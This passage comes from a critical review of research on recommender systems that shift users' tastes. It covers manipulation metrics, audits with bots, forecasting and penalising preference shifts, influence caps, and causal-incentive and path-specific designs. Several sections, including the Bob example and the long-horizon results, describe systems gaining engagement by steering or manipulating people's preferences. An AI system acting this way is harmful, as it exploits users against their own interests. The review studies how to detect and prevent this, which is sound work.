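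Rystrøm's model holds the number of ratings constant. This makes statistical sense, because the barrier is a sum and grows with every rating, but it also affects what the trend means. If leaving a category had become harder, we would expect people to rate more books before leaving, and Rystrøm found no strong relation between that number and the year. The barrier grew for a given number of ratings, which happens if people give more stars or rate books that are more relevant to the category.

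More generous reviewing would be enough to raise the barriers. If everyone's ratings rose by a tenth, the totals, thresholds and barriers would all rise by a tenth, even if people read the same books. Rystrøm could check for this by giving every rating the same value and estimating the trend again.

The measure also excludes everyone who never leaves a category. Suppose half the thriller readers who lose interest have a barrier of 10 and the other half 30, for an average of 20. If the recommender then pushes thrillers so persistently that the second half never leave, they drop out of the data and the average falls to 10. The average barrier can therefore fall when leaving becomes harder, as well as rise for reasons unrelated to the recommender.

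### Clicks on things people did not favour

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a simulation framework to test whether new algorithms get more clicks by understanding users better or by exploiting the limits of their decision-making. Before any recommendations are made, the framework shows each simulated user every item on its own and records the probability of a click. The items with the highest probabilities are that user's favourites. The recommender then runs, and the researchers record its click rate and the share of clicks that go to favourites. If the click rate rises while the share going to favourites falls, they call it manipulation.

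One of their examples uses the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. A simulated traveller can choose between a fast, expensive journey, a slow, cheap one, and a decoy that is slower and more expensive than the cheap one. When she sees each journey on its own, she is most likely to choose the fast one. If the fast journey comes first in the list, the average click rate is 25.6 per cent and half of the clicks go to the fast journey. If the cheap journey and its decoy come first, the click rate rises to 26.4 per cent, but the fast journey's share of clicks falls to 24 per cent. Part of that fall comes from position, because the fast journey is now third and simulated travellers look at the third option only 60 per cent of the time.

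Zhu and colleagues combine the two changes in a manipulation score. Let *C* be the click rate of a list and *F* the favourites' share of its clicks, and let *C*₀ and *F*₀ be the same figures when the items are in order of the user's initial preferences. The score is

exp( max[(*F*₀ − *F*)/(*F*₀ + *F*), 0] + max[(*C* − *C*₀)/(*C* + *C*₀), 0] ).

A score of 1 means no manipulation. In the example, the first term is about 0.35 and the second about 0.02, so the score is about 1.44. Nearly all of the excess over 1 comes from the lost clicks on the favourite.

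Because the formula adds the two terms, a list can score well above 1 without gaining any clicks. If the favourites' share falls from 80 to 40 per cent while the click rate stays the same, the score is 1.40. A recommender that merely ranks items badly would therefore look manipulative. Zhu and colleagues say they are interested only in manipulation that works, but in one of their tests the highest-scoring of the three algorithms they trained got fewer clicks than the runner-up.

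That test used a model of user behaviour fitted to records of real web searches. Each simulated user saw five results at a time.

| Ranking | Click rate | Favourites' share of clicks |
|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 19.6% | 84% |
| Order with the most clicks | 23.2% | 55% |
| Three learning algorithms | 20.1–20.3% | 72–75% |

The learning algorithms had trained on an equal mixture of data from the other two rankings. When more of the data came from the click-maximising ranking, they generally got more clicks, and a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. This is probably the most useful finding for companies, because it suggests a new recommender can pick up manipulative patterns from its predecessor's logs even if nobody intends it to.

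Zhu and colleagues also simulated sequences of recommendations in which users' preferences could change. They measured preference shift by comparing each user's ranked list of favourites before and after, scoring identical lists 0 and lists with nothing in common 1. In one simulation, users had limited time, and better items used up less of it. A policy that planned ahead got a click rate of 38.6 per cent, compared with 36.3 per cent for one that followed users' initial interests. Only 28 per cent of the planning policy's clicks went to favourites, compared with 67 per cent for the other policy. The planning policy also shifted preferences about eight times as much, though both shifts were small (0.020 and 0.002).

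### Whether the definition assumes its answer

The planning policy did well by moving users towards topics with better items. A good teacher does much the same, but under the framework this counts as manipulation because the items were not among the users' initial favourites. Zhu and colleagues fix those favourites before the user has seen any recommendations, so their definition excludes discovery. The viewer who discovered true crime through a recommended documentary would also count as manipulated.

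The definition is easier to defend for a single list. Reordering the list doesn't change the traveller's options, and adding a bad journey tells her little about the others. If her choice changes, she probably hasn't discovered that she prefers slower journeys. But comparisons can be informative. A shopper may like a tent on its own, then change her mind when she sees a lighter one next to it, and her first reaction is not obviously the better guide to what she prefers.

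In longer sequences, the framework uses the user's initial preferences as its baseline. In a test based on data from NetEase Games, a policy trained to maximise clicks produced a preference shift of 0.77, but the supposedly unbiased policy of ranking items by users' initial preferences produced a shift of 0.65. Most of the shift would therefore have happened anyway, and only the difference of about 0.12 is evidence of the effect of pursuing clicks.

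Zhu and colleagues conclude from these tests that "real users" can be manipulated, but the tests used models fitted to records instead of real people. The models' behaviour outside the situations in those records is a guess. The preprint's abstract said that a high click rate "does not mean" a better understanding of users' initial preferences. In the journal version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), this became "does not necessarily mean", which is closer to what the simulations can support.

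### Bots that replay real viewing histories

Researchers can use automated accounts to test a real recommender without experimenting on real people. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, chose 125 viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users, 32 mostly centrist and 93 with varying amounts of far-right content. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed simple rules, picking the first sidebar video, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video.

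On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the bot that kept to the real person's viewing history. The difference was small for centrist histories and grew with the amount of far-right content in the history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating effect.

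The design isolates what the algorithm recommends. All four bots present YouTube with the same history and have no tastes, so a difference in what they watch next cannot come from differences between people or from a change of taste. Because the bots have no tastes, the experiment also cannot measure an induced shift in preferences. A person might want something different after watching 60 recommended videos, but a bot that takes the first video in the sidebar will keep doing so whatever it has watched.

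Calling the remaining difference "preference" also takes the person's tastes as given. The histories date from October 2021 to December 2022, by which time some viewers may already have been using YouTube for years. If earlier recommendations had given a viewer a taste for far-right videos, the experiment would attribute her viewing to her preferences, and the recommender would appear to be moderating them. YouTube had also changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, so the results are weak evidence of how it affected viewers before then.

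The bots don't choose from the recommendations as people do, either. If three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right, a bot that picks at random will watch far-right videos 10 per cent of the time. A person who always picks one of the three will watch nothing else, although YouTube recommended every video she saw. Comparing her with the bot attributes the other 90 percentage points to her preferences, whereas counting clicks attributes all of her viewing to the recommender. The recommender's effect depends on what she would have watched without the sidebar, which can't be inferred from her history because the sidebar was always there.

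In a second experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from far-right viewers' histories and then switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, regardless of how long the earlier history was. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long history. This experiment measures the effort of leaving a category much better than Barrier-to-Exit does, because it records what the recommender offers after the user's behaviour changes. It probably understates the effort for a person, though, because the bots never watched a far-right video after switching and had a supply of moderate videos ready.

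### Could users steer their own recommendations?

Auditors with access to a recommender can also measure how much a user could change its recommendations to her. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) defines a user's future reachability for an item as the highest probability that the system would recommend it to her after a given number of steps, across all the ways she could rate what it shows her in the meantime. For past reachability, the auditor changes the ratings she has already given, retrains the system and finds the highest probability that it would now recommend the item. Stability measures how little other people's ratings can change her recommendations.

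Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who gets only cat videos. If she develops an interest in dogs and starts engaging with dog videos, but still gets only cats, she has little control over her future recommendations. If rating the cat videos badly in the past would have given her a more varied feed, they do not regard the narrow feed as a violation of her agency. That conclusion seems premature, because she may have rated the videos highly after the service had already taught her to like them, in which case she had control but no reason to use it.

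Sharma and colleagues tested their measures on about a million ratings from MovieLens. Both the user and other people had more influence over the user's recommendations from a simple matrix-factorisation recommender than over those from a neural network that processes ratings in sequence. More complex recommenders may therefore be harder for their users to steer, though one comparison on one data set is weak evidence.

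The amount of randomness in the recommendations also affected how much control users had. In these systems, an item's probability of being recommended is proportional to *e*^(β*s*), where *s* is its predicted score and a higher β means less randomness. If 100 films all have a score of 0, each has a 1 per cent chance. If a user's new ratings then raise one film's score to 1, its chance becomes 2.2 per cent when β is 0.8 and 60 per cent when β is 5. Likewise, in the experiments, editing five past ratings sometimes made a film about a thousand times as likely to appear when β was 5, but the increase was usually slight when β was 0.8. The paper concludes that more randomness gives users more control, but its measurements don't support that.

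Random slates may be a good baseline for measuring induced shifts, but they give users almost no control over what they see. A service that used them would score poorly on reachability even though it wasn't steering anyone.

High reachability is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the auditor searches for the most effective ratings, and these may be false, such as one star for a film the user loved. An ordinary user doesn't know which ratings would work and may not want to lie about her tastes. Sharma and colleagues could make the measure more realistic by allowing only ratings that a person with a particular new taste would honestly give.

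Even that version would measure only whether a user can change her recommendations, so it would not detect a change in her tastes. The viewer who moved from football to true crime might be able to get her football highlights back with five honest ratings. But if the service has changed her taste, she has no reason to try, and the audit would still find that she controls her recommendations.

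## Can unwanted shifts be estimated and penalised before a system is deployed?

Records and audits can only cover a recommender that people have already used. A company choosing between two new versions would want to know beforehand how each would change its users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose training a model on old logs to forecast how people's preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet. The company then scores the forecast changes, and can use the score to compare versions or as a penalty while training one.

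### Learning tastes from choices

Researchers could calculate the probability of each future taste exactly if they knew how each slate changes a user's hidden state. Because they don't, Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the calculation. The network takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability for each taste she might have at the next step. An assumed choice model, such as the logit model, then converts those probabilities into a prediction of what she will pick.

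Suppose the network estimates from a viewer's history that there is a 70 per cent chance she prefers crime and a 30 per cent chance she prefers football. The next slate has one video of each kind. According to the choice model, a crime fan picks the crime video 90 per cent of the time and a football fan picks it 20 per cent of the time. The predicted chance that she picks it is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 per cent. If she picks football instead, training adjusts the network to give more weight to a football taste after histories like hers. Training doesn't require data on what she really likes, because it scores the network only on how well it predicts choices.

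### Simulating a recommender that nobody has used

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, a program repeats four steps:

1. The network reads the user's history and outputs probabilities for her next taste.
2. The new recommender picks a slate based on the same history.
3. The program draws a choice at random, using the predicted probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history and starts again.

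Each run produces one possible future for that user, and the average over many runs is the forecast. The program can also forecast for new users by starting from an empty history.

Unwanted shifts are hard to estimate from logs because a new recommender soon produces histories unlike any in them. If the old service never offered more than two crime videos in a row, its logs contain no examples of how ten in a row affect people. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will come from many different policies. Large services do test many versions, but the logs from all of them may have the same gaps, for example if every version stops offering crime videos to people who refuse them.

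The logs also have to include whatever the old recommender used to pick its slates. Suppose it showed more crime videos to people in one city, where interest in crime was already growing, and the logs leave out where people live. The network could then attribute the growing interest to the videos.

### Starting again from the first day

These forecasts begin with users as they are now, after years of earlier recommendations. To estimate how their tastes would have developed if a different policy had been used from the first day, Carroll and colleagues use two more networks. The first estimates a user's initial taste from her later choices. The second uses that estimate to simulate her choices under the other policy. No log records the same person's history under two policies, so the second network learns by reconstructing each user's actual history from the estimate of her initial taste.

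Only the initial taste carries over from the first network to the second. A seventeen-year-old and a forty-year-old may like football equally in January, but the teenager is more likely to grow out of it. Given the same starting taste, the second network would predict the same change for both on average. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this loss of information makes the estimates less accurate, and the second network did somewhat worse in their tests than the others.

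### Judging her choices by another taste

Carroll and colleagues turn the forecasts into a score, *D*, which measures how far a policy departs from "safe shifts", such as the changes people would undergo with random slates. If *u* is the user's taste under the policy, *v* is her taste under the safe shift and *x* is the item she picks, each choice contributes *u*ᵀ*x* − *v*ᵀ*x*, the item's value by her actual taste minus its value by the safe one. *D* is the sum of these differences over all her choices, averaged over the choices she might make.

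Suppose our viewer's taste for sport and crime was (0.8, 0.1) in January and is now (0.3, 0.7). With random slates it would have become (0.5, 0.4).

| Video she picks | Value by current taste | Value by January taste | Value by random-slate taste | Contribution to *D* (January) | Contribution to *D* (random slates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime documentary | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Football clip | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

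If she picks one of each, *D* is only 0.1 against either baseline, although her taste has changed greatly. An ordinary distance is never negative, so it could not cancel out like this. *D* is better understood as how much of her engagement depends on the change in her taste. Carroll and colleagues say other measures could easily replace it.

The penalised objective subtracts a multiple of *D* from engagement for each of two baselines, the user's initial tastes and her tastes under random slates. In the experiments, the value of her choices by her current taste, by her initial taste and by her random-slate taste all had equal weight. Up to a constant factor, this is the same as subtracting a third of each *D* from engagement. (One line of pseudocode in an appendix adds *D* to the reward, which would encourage shifts. The derivation beside it subtracts *D*, so the plus sign is probably a slip.)

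In the example, the documentary scores 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.2 and the football clip scores 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.6. The penalised recommender would therefore score higher if she picked the clip, even though she now values the documentary more. Carroll and colleagues defend the sum as a hedge between several reasonable definitions of value, since plain engagement doesn't penalise even a complete replacement of someone's tastes. But if this viewer was happy to discover crime content, the hedge works against her. Ashton and Franklin consider the reasoning behind the penalty promising but its execution "lacking", because it ignores which changes users want.

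### A test on simulated users

Testing the method requires knowing what users really prefer, so Carroll and colleagues simulated users. They represented each taste and each type of content as a direction on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points in the same direction as her taste, 0 if it is at a right angle and −1 if it is opposite.

All the users started with tastes near 130 degrees. How consistently they chose what they valued, measured by the parameter β, depended on their tastes, with peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. Choosing from an even mix of content, a user at 80 degrees would get an average value of about 0.45 per choice, and one at 270 degrees would get about 0.86 because she picks fewer things she doesn't like. A recommender trained on engagement therefore gains by moving users to 270 degrees. Under random slates, most users drifted to 80 degrees.

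The researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, using 7,500 to train the network and the rest to check it. The network's forecast of how tastes would drift under random slates resembled what the simulated users did. The researchers then trained myopic and long-horizon recommenders with and without the penalty. To test the penalty separately from the forecasts, they first trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users and calculated the scores from the true rules. The table gives average totals per user, and *D* is calculated from those averages.

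| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by initial tastes | Value by random-slate tastes | Sum of the three | *D* against random slates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | 0.71 |

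Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one, but its users' choices had almost no value when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty cut its *D* against random slates from 8.58 to 0.71. Against initial tastes, *D* became negative (5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93), so on average people's choices had more value by their initial tastes than by their tastes when they chose.

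Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30 per cent loss that the paper describes as slight but that few companies would accept voluntarily. Oddly, the penalty raised the myopic recommender's engagement. This gain may be luck, because the paper calls the behaviour of myopic systems under the penalty "somewhat arbitrary".

The result does not depend much on weighting the three measures equally. The penalised long-horizon policy beats the unpenalised one as long as the values measured by initial tastes and by random-slate tastes each get at least about a fifth of the weight given to current engagement. Below that, the unpenalised policy scores higher.

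### When the user model is only an estimate

A company would not know the true rules, and it could hardly train a manipulative policy on its customers. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the test using the network in place of the users, both to train the long-horizon recommenders and to estimate their scores. When they evaluated these recommenders under the true rules, the penalised one scored 15.52 on the sum and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the penalty still worked when training used only a model learned from choices.

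The estimated scores were less accurate. This table compares them with the true scores for all four long-horizon recommenders, again with *D* calculated from the published values.

| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Estimated sum | True *D* | Estimated *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Trained on the users, penalised | 16.05 | 14.87 | 0.71 | 1.54 |
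| Trained on the model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Trained on the model, penalised | 15.52 | 15.15 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the estimates rank the policies correctly. They do for each penalised policy and its unpenalised counterpart, which is the comparison that matters most, but they reverse the order of the two penalised policies. The model also underestimated the largest shifts by 39 and 59 per cent, probably because the policies that caused them led users to preferences that were rare in the training data.

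The training data were also unusually helpful. In half of the histories, the recommender picked each slate at random from a set in which every slate concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix 80 per cent of the time and one of those concentrated slates otherwise. The network was therefore trained on how people with many different tastes responded to many kinds of content, and much of its data came from recommendations close to the random baseline. A real service mostly shows people what it predicts they will like, so estimates based on its logs would probably be worse.

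### A score that is both target and yardstick

Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender to maximise the same sum they used to evaluate it. Its high score shows that a recommender can learn to reduce the penalised shifts, and how much engagement it loses by doing so, but not that the sum measures what matters. They rely on graphs of users' tastes over time to show that. The unpenalised policy gathers almost everyone in one region of the circle. They find this potentially concerning and ask what it would mean if the circle represented political views. The worry is reasonable, but the graph would look the same if the policy had helped everyone discover a genre they loved.

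A stronger test would judge the policies by a measure not used in training. The researchers could program some changes of taste to come from discovery and others from an exploited weakness, and see which kind the penalty prevents. It would probably prevent both, because *D* depends only on what people pick and how much they value it.

Carroll and colleagues also chose an environment in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences, and they note that real settings may not have this property. By comparison, steering added little reward in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans. Other simplifications in Carroll and colleagues' environment may hide problems. Users had to pick something from every slate, so nobody could leave in frustration. Every taste vector had the same length, so a taste could change direction but not grow stronger, although Carroll and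 colleagues give strong tastes as one of two reasons why a recommender might gain from changing people.

### Tastes that users choose for themselves

Whether the simulated users are manipulated at all depends on why their tastes change. Carroll and colleagues adapted their rules for how tastes change from an economic theory in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021). In that theory, people choose their worldviews partly for the satisfaction they expect from them, and these worldviews affect how they judge their experiences.

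A person considering a new worldview thinks about what she would do if she held it. She then judges that action from both her current worldview and the new one, giving the current one a weight of λ and the new one 1 − λ. Bernheim and colleagues call the trait behind these weights mindset flexibility. Carroll and colleagues set λ to 0.9, which makes their users rather inflexible.

Suppose a football fan values an evening of football at 0.5 and an evening of crime videos at 0.2. If she became a crime fan, she would value the crime videos at 0.9. When both are on offer, keeping her taste is worth 0.5 and changing it is worth 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, so she remains a football fan. If the service stops offering football, she will watch crime videos whatever her taste. Keeping her taste is then worth only 0.2, while changing it is still worth 0.27. In the simulation the choice is partly random,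 but users tend towards the better option.

The recommender can therefore change people's tastes by changing what they expect to see. Carroll and colleagues' main addition to the theory is the user's belief about future slates, which exaggerates whatever is common in the current one. If two-thirds of a slate is crime and the rest is football, a user expects 89 per cent of what comes next to be crime, because the model cubes the ratio of crime to football, turning 2 to 1 into 8 to 1.

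This doesn't look much like manipulation. At each step the user picks the taste she expects to suit her best, and the move to crime raises the value of her evenings from 0.5 to 0.9. Bernheim and colleagues prove in an online appendix that even someone who wrongly expects never to change again moves only towards worldviews that make her more satisfied with what she does. By that standard, the users who end up at 270 degrees have done well.

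However, the proof assumes that the available actions stay the same, but a recommender controls what is on offer. Suppose our football fan would value crime videos at only 0.4 as a crime fan. Once football disappears, changing is worth 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22, which is still more than 0.2. Changing is therefore sensible, but it leaves her with evenings worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 she started with. If the service has plenty of football and withholds it because crime fans click more reliably, she has a good reason to complain, even though she chose her new taste.

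The weight on her current taste also doesn't protect her for long. After each change, the new taste becomes the current one, so a series of small steps can leave her with a taste she would have rejected at the start. In one example in the appendix, a person moves through a series of mixed worldviews in this way, although each step takes her towards a worldview under which she is happier. The simulation is therefore compatible both with people adapting contentedly to what is available and with a service exploiting their willingness to adapt, and *D* does not distinguish between the two.

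### What a real application would need

A brief search found no later work that applies the forecasting method to real users' records. The nearest study is Rystrøm's analysis of Amazon book ratings, which uses a quite different measure, Barrier-to-Exit. Rystrøm recommends that future measures cover everyone who uses a service, because his leaves out people who haven't rated several items in the same category. The forecasting method would do this, since it can simulate anyone with a history.

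Carroll and colleagues expect real people to be harder to model than their simulated ones. Real tastes depend on beliefs about the world as well as about the feed, and learning such effects might take far more data, and more varied data. They also point out that their "preferences" describe what a person is inclined to pick at the moment, not what she wants in the long term. A viewer who wants to watch less late at night but keeps clicking would appear in the model as someone who likes watching late at night.

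A company could test part of the method quite cheaply. It would train the network on last year's logs and forecast what a group of users would choose from random slates over the next two months. It would then show random slates to such a group and compare their choices with the forecast. If the forecasts of behaviour were wrong, the company would have no reason to trust the forecasts of taste. Carroll and colleagues agree that accurate predictions of behaviour would give some confidence in the method, although the estimates of taste would still depend on the choice model.

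### Caps instead of a penalty

A penalty lets the recommender accept a loss on one measure in return for a gain on another. With equal weights, it will accept a loss of 1 as judged by a user's initial taste for a gain of slightly more than 1 as judged by her current taste. Kanwal and Tran propose limits that a system may not exceed for any gain in engagement. Their framework, Constructive Alignment, covers AI systems in general and includes five constraints on how a system may affect people. One of them, "bounded influence", limits how far a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy.

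At each step, the designers calculate the distance between the preferences they expect under the system and those they expect under the baseline. The constraint requires that this distance never exceed a maximum, δ, and that the sum of the distances over the whole period not exceed a budget, *B*. The baseline policy always satisfies both limits, so the company always has at least one policy it may use.

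In the jazz example, the listener's liking reached 0.7 after a year with a recommender but would have reached 0.4 with random slates. If that 0.3 gap grew evenly, by 0.025 a month, the twelve monthly distances add up to 1.95. If she then stays 0.3 above the baseline, the second year adds another 3.6, even though the recommender has moved her no further. Had the whole gap opened in the last month of the first year, that year's total would have been only 0.3. The budget therefore counts a lasting change in taste again every month, so an early change uses up more of it than a late one of the same size. To stay within the budget, a service might have to steer people away from music they discovered years ago.

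Kanwal and Tran present the step-by-step maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline. With δ at 0.3 and the baseline at 0.4, a listener's liking could jump from 0.1 to 0.7 in a month without breaking the rule, while a gap that took ten years to reach 0.31 would break it. Designers could limit speed by applying Krakovna and colleagues' stepwise comparison each month, starting from the listener's current taste. The monthly differences would then add up to 0.3 over the first year, and a taste that merely lasted would add no further penalty.

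The formula also compares expected preferences, which are averages, so a company that applied it to its users as a group would miss opposite shifts that cancel out. The company could avoid this by measuring the distance for each user before averaging.

The paper reports no experiments and leaves the distance measure, both limits and the baseline for others to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor for a teaching system. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing path is harmful, as in addiction. If someone would go on craving gambling videos under random slates, a recommender that helped them lose interest would use up its permitted shift.

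Any cap also requires an estimate of preferences, which nobody can observe. Kanwal and Tran suggest instead comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation, which is similar to using a set of test videos. Before deployment, however, a model has to predict those choices too. If Carroll and colleagues had set a limit of 4 on *D* against random slates, the first unpenalised recommender would have passed, because their learned model gave an estimate of 3.53. The true figure was 8.58.

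## Can a recommender be designed so that it has no reason to shift preferences?

Penalties and caps require a company to measure how far a user's tastes have shifted and decide how much of a shift is acceptable. Another approach is to change the reward so that the recommender gains nothing by shifting those tastes. Nobody would then have to decide which tastes are good, which is difficult for music and even more difficult for politics.

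### One recommender as a causal diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses a system that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. The paper uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the system's decision and its reward. The user's original opinions affect the system's model of her, which informs its choice of posts. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, because the posts influence the user's opinions, which then affect her later clicks.

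The problem is that the system can gain clicks by changing the user's opinions. Suppose it could show her one post and separately give her the opinions that another post would have produced. If this would change the expected number of clicks under the best policy, Everitt and colleagues say the system has an instrumental control incentive over her opinions. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the opinions, to the reward. If there is no such chain, engineers can rule out the incentive without knowing the size of any effect in the diagram. If there is one, the incentive is possible, but the diagram doesn't show how strong it is.

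### Paying for the original user's clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. The user's real clicks no longer count toward the reward, so the recommender cannot raise it by changing her opinions. It is still rewarded for showing her things she likes.

Suppose a football fan clicks on 60 per cent of football clips and 20 per cent of crime clips, and seeing one crime clip would raise her rate for crime to 90 per cent. Over three recommendations, crime clips bring an average of 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2 real clicks, while football clips bring 1.8. A recommender rewarded for real clicks therefore does better by changing her preferences. The model of her original preferences predicts only 0.6 clicks from three crime clips and 1.8 from three football clips, so a recommender rewarded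 for predicted clicks keeps showing her football.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. Everitt and colleagues warn that its predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts, and suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the service offered it on its own. This is hard to do with ordinary logs because the users in them have already seen years of recommendations.

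*Discovering Agents* (2022) questions the method. Under one plausible interpretation, the redesigned recommender would still behave differently if posts influenced people differently, which suggests that it influences them in a goal-directed way. This could happen if engineers trained the click model on people whom earlier posts had changed. The paper concludes that such diagrams reliably show incentives only if nothing in them except the system's decision adapts to how the rest works.

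### Cutting the path through her tastes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the idea to systems that make many decisions in a row. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action, and "robust" otherwise. Their main example of something delicate is a user's preferences.

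A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part of the system, which here is a user's tastes. To score a crime clip, the designers simulate what happens if the recommender shows it and what happens if the recommender takes a default action instead, such as showing something at random. They then calculate the user's clicks as if she had seen the crime clip but her tastes had developed as they would under the default. Since her tastes in this calculation don't depend on what the recommender shows, it gains nothing by changing them.

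Designers can fill in those tastes by simulating a default policy they trust, applying a general rule for how tastes develop, or holding the user's tastes fixed. Farquhar and colleagues consider the default policy the most principled choice, and they classify the model of the original user's preferences as a case of holding tastes fixed. Choosing a default policy means choosing a baseline, which brings back the difficulties already described for random slates and inaction.

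In a small game that illustrates the objective, an agent can fetch an ice cream by a long path for a reward of 1 or by a short path for a reward of 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person would still be there even after a push, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for another reason, it takes the short path, because it starts each calculation from the current situation. Similarly, a recommender built this way would start offering crime videos if a friend had got the viewer interested in them. It would also make use of a taste that it had created by accident.

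### Side effects

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, where users become more interested in the topics they see. They treated preferences as delicate but users' loyalty to the service as robust, reasoning that a service may build loyalty by serving people well. Preferences drifted more slowly with the path-specific recommenders than with ordinarily trained ones, while accuracy was similar and loyalty differed little. All three ways of filling in users' tastes worked about equally well.

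However, the drift did not stop. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender causes more because it shows people the same topics more often. Krueger and colleagues had instead moved each copy of the recommender to a new group of users at every step, so that it would benefit less from the users it had changed. In the new test, this slowed the drift at first, but it later made the recommendations more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting further.

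Removing a recommender's incentive to shift preferences makes it safe only if its unintended effects on users are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability, and compare it to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. But they also point out that the content a user finds most interesting may happen to radicalise her. The mere-exposure experiments suggest a milder risk, because repeating something neutral can make people like it, whatever the reason for the repetition. No number of harmless examples can prove that a system is stable, since a single harmful one would disprove it.

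Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. If loyalty includes checking the app compulsively, treating loyalty as robust leaves the recommender with an incentive to encourage compulsive checking.

No experiment can measure a path-specific effect beyond a single step without further assumptions. The calculation needs a user whose loyalty reflects the videos she saw but whose tastes developed as if she had not seen them. No real user is like this, because loyalty affects what people watch, which affects what they come to like. Farquhar and colleagues can calculate the effect in a simulation, but a company would need to model how its users change, and building that model is also the hardest part of estimating induced shifts.

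### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues (2024) examine what a system should maximise if people's preferences can change. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of software that acts step by step. It has a set of possible states of the world, a set of available actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect her evaluations. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change which cognitive state she is in.

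Any of these reward functions can score any step, including steps when the user is in a different cognitive state. She can therefore object today to a future in which she is happily manipulated.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

| Action | Value to Bob in his natural state | Value to Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
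|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

A recommender trained to maximise engagement over many steps scores each step by the user's current cognitive state. Showing a user, Bob, conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step, when he is still in his natural state, and 100 at every later step. The total is 0 after two steps, compared with 20 for doing nothing, and 100 after three steps, compared with 30. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore scores higher by influencing Bob. In his natural state, Bob would never want to be shown conspiracy theories, even at times when he had become a conspiracy theorist.

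Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible cognitive states, where the change from one to the other is permanent. If the average reward after the change is higher than any average the system could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change, however much reward it loses at first. For example, a change that loses 1,000 units of reward at first and then adds 0.1 every evening makes up that loss after 10,000 evenings.

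Such a system can even act against what every version of the person wants. In another example, a person in her original state values inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In her influenced state, she values them at 25 and 20. She prefers inaction in both states, but three steps of inaction score only 15, whereas influencing her twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by moving her to a state where she scores everything higher. Adding these scores assumes that a 20 means the same in both states, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that this is justified.

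### Clickbait and short horizons

Influencing Bob benefits the recommender only after three steps, so a myopic recommender would not influence him. But myopic training can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust the service less afterwards.

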